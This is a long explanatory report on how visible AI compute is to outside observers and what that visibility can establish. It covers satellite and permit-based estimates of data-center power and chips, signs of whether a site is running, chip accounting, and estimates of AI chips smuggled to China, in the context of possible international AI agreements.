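# Whether AI Compute Will Stay Visible Through 2040, and What Visible Compute Can Prove

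## What it means for AI compute to be visible

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, or the amount of calculation they do with it. Most of the compute behind today's leading systems comes from specialized chips, housed by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. Buildings of that size show up in satellite images, permits and power contracts, so people outside a company or country can learn something about its AI work without asking. Enforcing export controls on chips already depends on knowing where the chips go, and several proposed international agreements on AI would depend on it far more. How long compute will stay this visible, and how much anyone can conclude from seeing a data center, are open questions.

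### Chips, data centers and the work they do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, the developer produces or changes the weights by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding, and AI chips perform many thousands of these operations at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known type. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium.

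A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Analysts measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates that the first model in its dataset trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

A rough calculation shows why a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP calls for a large site. An H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If a developer keeps its chips at 40 percent of that peak, 100,000 H100s finish the run in about 29 days, while 760 take more than ten years. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers have mostly put them close together on fast links, which concentrates the power demand and heat in one place.

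Inference also needs a lot of hardware, but for a different reason. Lennart Heim, an information scientist at RAND, explained it in a January 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. A model trained to reason writes much more text before it answers, so a reply that used to take one second may take ten, and the chips are unavailable to other users during that time.

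The definition of a single data center is partly a convention. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they run specialized AI hardware, share a hardware owner or an operator, and are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart). The buildings need not be networked, so one entry on the list is not always one machine. In late November 2026, Epoch covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, which is the electricity for the computing equipment alone. With cooling and other overhead, the sites' capacity was 19.6 GW. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. The figure in "one-gigawatt data center" could therefore refer to IT power, total capacity, or average consumption.

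Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be very useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection of the world's chip supply, defines this unit as processing performance relative to one H100. A chip with twice the H100's peak rate counts as two H100e. The conversion leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which matter as much as the peak rate for some workloads.

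Power and H100e can rank the same sites differently. The largest site by IT power that Epoch knows of is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts (MW) and about 818,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 MW, but about 1.11 million H100e. The Indiana site has roughly 790 H100e per MW and the Memphis site 1,180, probably because Amazon installs its own Trainium chips. Someone who estimated compute from power alone, assuming the same chips at both sites, would wrongly conclude that the Indiana site had more.

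Chips that cannot yet run anything should be counted separately from operational compute, which means chips that are installed, powered and able to work. Operational compute lags behind purchases and plans. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put that year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at roughly $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP. Part of that sum pays for sites still under construction, so it cannot be converted directly into a number of running chips. Chips can also sit in storage. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, from December 2026, mentions talk of a large stockpile of Nvidia's H200 chips in Hong Kong. If the stockpile exists, it is compute that someone could use later, but it is not operational.

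### The case for watching compute

A developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives reasons for concentrating on the chips (the views are the scientists' own, not the UN's). The first is that compute is necessary. Training the most capable systems requires huge computing resources, and the amount has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, a factor of about a million. Compute is also detectable, because development on that scale takes large clusters of physical equipment, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

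The Board adds properties that matter more for controlling compute than for observing it. Compute is excludable, because a government can withhold chips, unlike files, which anyone can copy. It is quantifiable in operations per second, memory or connections between devices. Its production is also concentrated, with one company, Taiwan's TSMC, making about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

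This is a good argument about the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given date. It is weaker for any fixed level of ability, because the compute needed to reach that level falls as methods improve. The Hindustan Times article notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek has trained powerful models with a fraction of the computing power of its American rivals. A system that needs fewer chips is also harder to find, because it can be housed in a smaller building.

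The Board says a more immediate problem is that developers can get around checks based on a chip's location or shipping history by renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction. It also reports that experts disagree widely about checks inside the hardware. Their estimates for a system that rival states could use range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

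### Visible to whom, and down to what size

AI compute is visible, or detectable, to a particular observer if that observer can establish a particular fact about it without relying on the owner's word. A claim that compute is visible is too vague to assess unless it specifies the observer, the fact, and the smallest amount of compute that counts.

How visible AI compute is depends on who is looking. Public analysts work from what anyone can buy or look up. Epoch bases its estimates on high-resolution satellite imagery, permits and knowledge of how companies build data centers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach users in China. A state with intelligence services has all of this, plus its own satellites, intercepted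 communications and human sources. It seldom publishes what it finds, so public analysts' results are best read as a lower bound on what a capable state could know. Inspectors with access can count the racks and read serial numbers, but only at sites that someone has declared or that someone else has already found.

Whether compute is visible depends just as much on what one is trying to establish. Analysts can have a fair idea of a country's total compute without knowing where most of it is. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in April 2026, one analyst tried to count every chip that China had procured by any route, while another worked backward from what the country's models would need for training and for serving users. Working separately, both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but each estimate had large uncertainties, and an inspector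 could not use a national total to decide which sites to visit.

Whether compute counts as visible also depends on the smallest amount that matters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a US rule of November 2026 that requires exporters to get a license before they ship chips to a foreign data center where Chinese companies can use more than roughly the equivalent of 760 H100s. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, a cluster of that size draws about 1 MW, a thousandth of the power of the site in Indiana. If public analysts found every site above 100 MW in a country but missed most of its 1 MW clusters, it would be defensible to call compute there either visible or not visible, depending on the threshold used.

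A rule can also set its threshold by the amount of computation instead of the amount of hardware. The model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits the FLOP used in a training run. Such a limit does not correspond to any single size of building, because a small cluster can do the same computation as a large one by running longer. Under the assumptions used above for Grok-3, 760 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year.

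### From a building to what came out of it

The facts that an observer might want to establish form a ladder, which starts at the building and leads away from it:

1. A site exists.
2. It has a certain capacity.
3. It is running.
4. A certain party uses it.
5. It ran a certain workload, meaning a computing job such as a training run, an experiment or serving a model to users.
6. That workload produced a certain model.
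7. The model has certain capabilities.
8. Someone put it to certain uses.

Each rung requires evidence beyond what establishes the one below it. The two sites compared earlier show this for capacity, and the chips in Hong Kong show it for operation. The gap is wider for users, because the owner of a data center often rents it out. Epoch's name for the Indiana site, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, includes both the AI developer and the owner, but few tenants elsewhere are as easy to identify. ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that roughly a fifth of China's compute supply comes from remote access, meaning chips in data centers that Chinese companies use over a network. In April, before it built a new model of Chinese compute, it had put the share at more than a third. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that the Hindustan Times cites, puts it at nearly a quarter. A perfect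 map of the world's data centers would not settle the disagreement, because it would not show which customers use the chips.

Knowing who uses a data center's chips doesn't tell an observer which workloads they run. Epoch's definition of an AI data center covers sites where developers experiment on models, train them and deploy them, and the same chips can do all of this in a single week. To identify the workloads, an observer needs a workload record, which is evidence of which workloads ran on which chips and what they produced, in a form that someone other than the operator can check. Satellite images can't provide such a record. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of all the compute it uses, with an entry for every workload and the GPU-hours it took.

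Even a perfect record of AI compute would not show what the resulting model can do or how people use it. Determining what the model can do requires testing, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of AI systems are inadequate to verify them to other parties. Use is even harder to establish, because the model's weights are a file that can be copied and run in a building that had no part in the training. Some uses also take place outside data centers. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects a combination of technical and political barriers to verifying some AI activities, and gives the detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in weapons as a case where the political barriers are severe.

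Evidence about chips sometimes comes from the models they were used to build. ChinaTalk reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese companies show signs of work done on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which these companies could only have rented or smuggled. If he is right, an observer can learn from a published model that certain chips exist and did certain work, but not where they are. The method doesn't work on a model that its developer keeps secret.

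### Two questions about 2040

The date 2040 comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026 as a policy recommendation, not a prediction. It describes a US-China agreement, reached in 2029, that delays superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. The agreement works only if, for as long as it lasts, each side can establish where nearly all existing chips are and where new ones go.

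Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likened the plan's politics to a fairy tale. The plan's condition about chips is still worth examining, because any agreement that limits AI by limiting compute has to meet some version of it.

That condition raises two questions. One is whether most of the world's compute will be visible in 2040, and the other is whether all the compute sufficient for a dangerous capability will be. Even if most compute is visible, enough for a dangerous capability could still be hidden.

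Suppose the world has 100 million H100e, the total that the AI Futures Project forecast in 2025 for the end of 2027, and observers can locate 99 percent of it. That leaves one million H100e hidden. If a dangerous system takes 5 million H100e to develop, nobody can build one in secret with the hidden compute. If it takes 50,000, the hidden compute is enough for twenty such projects, even though the visible share is the same. Heim estimated the hardware behind the leading systems of January 2025 at around 20,000 chips.

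The amount of compute needed to train a dangerous AI will also change over time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, concedes that agreements between parties who distrust each other become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Observers might then locate 99.9 percent of the world's compute and still be unable to rule out a dangerous system on the rest.

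## How outsiders find an AI data center, estimate its size and tell whether it is running

Epoch AI's database of data centers is probably the most detailed public map of where AI chips run. (SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a comparable model but sells it to companies.) According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts build each entry by finding a site, collecting pictures and documents about it, and then estimating its power and chips. Their results are a fair guide to what an outsider can establish without spies.

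### Finding the site

Epoch's analysts start their search mostly from news stories, company announcements, social media posts, other people's databases and Epoch's own older list of GPU clusters, and rarely from satellite images. The New York Times first alerted them to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Companies reuse their designs, so each site the analysts identify makes the same company's next one easier to recognize. The analysts also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

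From above, a data center is a large flat-roofed box, much like a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, offers a simple test: if only trucks and loading areas line the edges of the building, it is probably a warehouse. Epoch looks for a combination of three features:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof;
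- backup generators, usually diesel, in a row along the building;
- a substation, which in the United States looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables.

These features vary by country. Substations in China are often inside a rectangular building with cables coming out of it, and the Federation notes that hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put them indoors.

The Federation doubts that analysts can find data centers by scanning images alone. Even the biggest buildings may look too generic to identify, and smaller data centers can occupy ordinary commercial premises. Recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, too much to cover a whole country on a research budget. Outsiders therefore find most sites because someone has already written about them, and an owner trying to hide a site would leave far fewer such leads.

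Local permits give details that pictures can't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to keep everything running. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. But some local governments don't put their permits online, and practice varies even more outside the United States.

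### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that power is the first thing analysts want to know about a site, and that they often have little direct information about it but can estimate it from the cooling.

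They begin by identifying the type of equipment. An air-cooled chiller has many small fans in a grid; the ones at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 each. A cooling tower, which sheds heat by evaporating water, has a few large fans. The analysts then count the units, count the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the unit's floor space, for which they need pictures with pixels of about 30 cm or less. Epoch has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products, and the model converts these measurements into the amount of heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

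IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

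One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 211.7 MW by the industry's standard conversions. The close match confirms the cooling capacity but not the IT power. Epoch's entry for the site gives each building just 79 MW of IT power, well under half of what the towers could nominally cool. Spare towers may account for some of the difference.

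Epoch says that, according to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. An earlier version of Epoch's page, which 404 Media quoted, attributed this range to fan speed, which analysts can't measure from a still picture. Epoch has seen smaller errors in practice. Where it had another value to compare with, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that value.

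That range probably understates the error at a new site, because Epoch tuned the model on the reference data after first finding larger errors. Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is a safer figure to use. By that measure, if Epoch estimates 100 MW, the actual figure is between about 71 and 140 MW 80 percent of the time. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* attributes a slightly wider range to Epoch, 66 to 150 percent at the same confidence, but Epoch's page now gives the narrower one.

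None of these ranges accounts for mistaking one type of equipment for another. When Epoch's analysts first studied Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW. They caught the error because that was far too much for a building of that size, but they might have missed an error that gave a plausible estimate. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without any obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't apply to them. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

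Epoch compares several estimates of a site's power because any one of them can be wrong. For Abilene it has six, some from direct reports and others from its models, ranging from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch settled on 147 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes a similar comparison by Epoch at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The cooling equipment on four buildings there implied 286 MW, the substation was rated at 304 MW and the backup generators totaled 230 MW. These three independent estimates differ somewhat, but all indicate a site of a few hundred megawatts.

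### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company discloses which chips it has installed and how many, and then Epoch can skip the cooling and work from the chips themselves, which it considers more trustworthy. Usually it has to estimate them from the power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside each server. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers equipment that the servers share, such as the switches between them. For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch uses a combined factor of 1.74. A hypothetical chip rated at 1,000 watts would therefore need 1,740 watts of IT power, so a 100 MW site could run about 57,000 of them. Epoch then multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers and divides by the H100's to get H100e.

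Satellite pictures can't show which chips a data center contains, so Epoch infers the type from its estimates of which chips each company owned, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For example, Epoch assumes that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much depends on this assumption. The site has three buildings, and Epoch expects two more because Google has cleared enough land for them. Epoch estimates that each of the five uses 79 MW. The last column below divides the compute that each building adds by 79 MW.

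| Building | In operation from | Site's IT power | Site's compute | H100e added per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 158 MW | 88,000 H100e | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 316 MW | 503,000 H100e | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 395 MW | 904,000 H100e | 5,080 |

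By mid-2028, the site's power is projected to grow by two-thirds and its compute to four and a half times the present level, raising compute per megawatt from about 840 to 2,290 H100e. The 2028 figures may well be wrong, because they depend on buildings that Google hadn't started when Epoch last saw the site and on chips that Epoch can only project. Among the buildings that already exist, Epoch estimates that the third has almost three times as much compute as the first, on the same power. The choice of chip can therefore change a compute estimate more than the typical error in the power estimate does. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with newer ones and left the cooling alone, the building would look the same from above.

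Differences between chip makers have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives that campus 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives another site in Inner Mongolia 123,000 on 221 MW. Both sites run Huawei's Ascend chips and have around 500 H100e per MW, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has nearly 1,200. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, so it is now the largest known site by power as well as by compute. Horinger has about 14 percent of Colossus 2's power but only between 5 and 6 percent of its compute.

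Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite imagery is of limited use for tracking compute, because it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation reports their view but replies that imagery is still valuable for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's record since then supports the Federation on power capacity, but Heim and Pilz are still right about the chips, which Epoch has to infer from sales.

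### How much of the world's compute Epoch has found

Epoch launched the database on November 4, 2025, with 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide. 404 Media quotes Epoch as putting this share at 15 percent, which means the database was missing about 85 percent. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, instead says Epoch's 15 percent estimate referred to a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities, but Epoch's own figures show that it was the share Epoch had found.

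Coverage has grown quickly since. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports more than 60 sites and about 27 percent of deployed compute for July 2026, though that total seems to include sites still under construction. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites on August 4, and by mid-September Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave 86 sites and 44 percent. The list has since reached 99 sites. Epoch's latest estimate of its coverage, for December 3, 2026, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because Epoch has to estimate the world total from chip sales.

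The other half is missing partly because of how Epoch chooses sites, so it shouldn't be called hidden. Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones, though many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute. Other sites have not yet been researched. The list is also heavily American. Liang counts only three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest, even though Epoch sets a lower size limit abroad to balance its coverage. It is hard to tell how many of China's missing sites are small and how many are large but poorly documented, because the list depends so much on news and permits.

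### Where pictures and announcements disagree

The Federation compared satellite pictures with what companies had said about two sites. One was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The construction company Khazna announced it in October 2024 and said it had broken ground. A free satellite picture from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. According to a press release on April 21, 2025, the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture from April 3 shows that the builders hadn't finished the foundations.

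That picture and the press release are eighteen days apart, so the picture alone wouldn't be conclusive. Later pictures leave much less doubt, because they show the steel only nearing completion in August. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna's schedule also slipped. In 2024 the company promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was giving December 2026 as the date for an "initial project phase". Someone relying only on the press releases would have known about the delay but still believed that the steel was up.

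At the other site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, aerial photographs revealed a permit breach in the spring of 2025. They showed 35 gas turbines, but xAI had permission for only 15 temporary ones. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite picture from October shows 12 turbines. Someone had commissioned a flight to take the aerial photographs. A satellite could have taken them too, but either way someone had to suspect a problem and pay for the pictures.

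The same site, Colossus, gives a rough test of Epoch's cooling method. Epoch's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. An estimate this rough can distinguish a very large site from a medium-sized one, but it can't show whether an owner has kept to an exact limit.

### Built, energized and loaded

A data center is built when its structure, cooling and electrical equipment are in place. It is energized when power reaches the servers and they can run. It is loaded while its chips are working, and the load can change from hour to hour. Announcements and databases often use "operational" for any of these three states.

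Ordinary satellite pictures are good evidence that a site is built. At Omaha, Epoch counted the first building as operational six months after its roof was finished and five months after the equipment around it looked complete. Epoch has weaker evidence that the third building is running. The latest picture, from May 2026, shows it almost complete, and Epoch assumes that it began operating at the end of June. That building accounts for more than half of the site's current compute.

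Epoch also looks at most sites only occasionally. It has five high-resolution images of Omaha, where construction began in late 2021, and seven of Horinger. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images much more often, but at ten meters per pixel these show cleared land and roofs, not fans. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data over time, marks the observation dates and treats the line between them as inference.

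A finished data center can stand idle for months. On March 9, 2026, SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring to investors, flew a thermal drone over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey. Industry data listed the first 50 MW unit as operational since October 2025, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that all of its rooftop cooling equipment was installed and cold. The second unit, listed as starting in February 2026, was still a steel frame. SynMax profits when investors distrust official dates, and one flight shows conditions on only one day. But the company published the thermal images, and the steel frame is strong evidence that the second unit had not started on schedule. An analyst who treated installed cooling equipment as proof of operation would have been wrong about the first unit, and relying on its listed start date would have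 meant counting it more than four months too early.

Very sharp ordinary satellite pictures sometimes show directly that a data center is running. The camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored streaks in the picture. Epoch used these streaks to date when three buildings at Horinger started running. In a picture from March 2026, its analysts also saw water vapor above the cooling towers of the first building but none above the fourth, which still had a crane over it. The comparison is useful because both buildings had the same weather. Vapor condenses less readily on a warm, dry day, so a missing plume then would be much weaker evidence that a building is idle.

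Spinning fans show that a building is getting rid of heat, but not how many of its chips are busy. For Horinger, Epoch multiplies capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of occupied racks in the whole development zone. The share on Huawei's campus may be different. 404 Media reports that Epoch concluded 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2 because the batteries looked complete, the turbines looked connected, and Elon Musk had said so on social media. The pictures made his claim plausible, but the number of chips came from the owner.

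Satellites with thermal cameras could in principle detect heat without a drone. The British company SatVu launched its second, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. Its pixels are 3.5 meters across, so one of Omaha's big fans covers a pixel or two, and the pictures might show which groups of cooling units are warm. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's pictures also show when a data center goes live, often days or weeks before any announcement, and which parts of a substation are under load. The Federation leaves thermal imagery to future research and says only that useful signatures would likely be visible. SatVu's own example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which illustrates a limit of the method, because heat looks much the same whether a chip is mining bitcoin or training a model.

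Clouds block thermal infrared light as well as visible light, and a satellite in low orbit sees a given site only briefly as it passes over, although SatVu also advertises monitoring around the clock, regardless of weather. A drone can fly under the clouds and see individual cooling units, but someone has to bring it to the site, which is difficult in a country whose government doesn't want it there. Even in the United States, SynMax schedules only one or two such flights a week across all its clients.

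Liquid cooling carries heat away from the chips, but equipment outside still has to release it. Liquid cooling does change how that equipment looks. Water-cooled chillers may be indoors, as the Federation notes, leaving only the cooling towers in view. An evaporative tower also releases much of its heat in water vapor, so it may look cooler to a thermal camera than a dry unit releasing the same amount of heat.

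Sites with several uses are harder to assess. Epoch's estimate for the Horinger campus leaves out one of its three zones, which lacks the dense cooling that Epoch associates with AI. If ordinary servers and AI chips shared a building, outsiders could not use its heat to tell them apart. A substation next to a data center can also mislead, because it may supply a neighboring factory.

The capacity of a site's electrical equipment sets an upper limit on the power it can draw. At Colossus, the local utility had published a satellite image marking an existing 8 MW substation and the location of a planned 150 MW one. The Federation noticed a third substation about the same size as the planned one and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. Consistent with this, the utility announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 142 MW from the new substation and 8 MW from the old, and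 had asked for another 150 MW. On-site turbines provide a similar limit if a permit lists the capacity of each. A data center's turbines may also be somewhere unexpected; xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi.

A data center's average power consumption is well below its capacity, so knowing the capacity isn't enough to tell how much power it is using. Grid operators publish some information about large new customers, but mostly about how much power they have requested. The best evidence of actual use is the utility's meter, which works at night and under clouds and records every rise and fall. The utility and its customer can read the meter, and a government can usually demand the readings, but public analysts rarely see them. The utility's meter doesn't record power generated on site, so even a government with the readings would have to add the output of any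 turbines there.

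## Counting chips from the factory to the data center

Epoch's map of data centers accounts for about half of the world's compute. A search for the rest can also start at the factory. Chip accounting means counting the chips that companies make, subtracting the ones somebody has located, and seeing how many are left over:

Missing chips = chips produced − chips located − chips retired or destroyed

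The method works without a picture of a hidden site or any suspicion of where one might be, but it can't show where the missing chips are.

Counting chips works best on a small scale. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is informative because both figures are counts of equipment at one company. It doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch says it is possible that none of them reached China.

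### A short list of manufacturers

Doing the same for the whole world is conceivable only because so few companies make AI chips. A ranking on Voronoi, a data graphics site, puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, about two-thirds of the total for the five designers it covers. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. TSMC makes the leading chips for all four American companies, while Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer.

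AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Outside China, nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so analysts can check their estimates of chip sales against the memory supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a check that compares the memory, packaging and silicon the estimated sales would have required with what the industry could supply.

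Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's unit sales from revenue. It divides the revenue from each type of chip by an average price, which is uncertain. For H100s sold in 2024, Epoch uses a price range of $25,000 to $32,000, so $10 billion of revenue could mean anywhere from 312,500 to 400,000 chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare test of these estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is close for an estimate from public accounts. Since a Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, the model was about 1.15 million H100e below Huang's figure for Blackwells and 300,000 above his figure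 for Hoppers. The net shortfall is about 850,000 H100e, though rounding in Huang's figures could explain some of it.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch's *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026, is the most detailed public estimate of how many reached China anyway. Epoch estimates the flow twice, once from chips that left legitimate supply chains and once from chips offered for sale in China, and combines the two estimates.

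For the first estimate, Epoch listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Almost 90 percent of this comes from an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, which Epoch counts as 141,000 H100e, and from Megaspeed's missing chips, which it counts as 111,000. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court.

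Epoch lowers the total from reported cases to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that 25 percent of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch based its assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same detected amount implies eight times as much smuggling at a 10 percent detection rate as at 80 percent. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

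The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, and generally between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller per year. After allowing for chips that bypass these sellers, Epoch gets a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch combines the two estimates into a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of China's. At the top of the interval, most of the compute in China would be smuggled. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval because Epoch averages random draws from both estimates. This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but the estimates share several cases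 and some press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Agreement with earlier work is also weaker support than it looks, because the estimates share a source. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers took around 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch based much of its second estimate on the CNAS model, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as the starting point for its own total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch's total is 47 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, mostly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. In number of chips, the difference is only 23 percent. A single news story can also change such estimates substantially, as when ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000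 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment came out.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. This assumes the whole difference was AI servers, which can't be confirmed from the customs totals. Searches of public records for individual chips and shipments have found far less. C4ADS identified 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese procurement records, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in trade data from 2023 to 2025. It considers these figures almost certainly too low.

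### An error larger than the quantity sought

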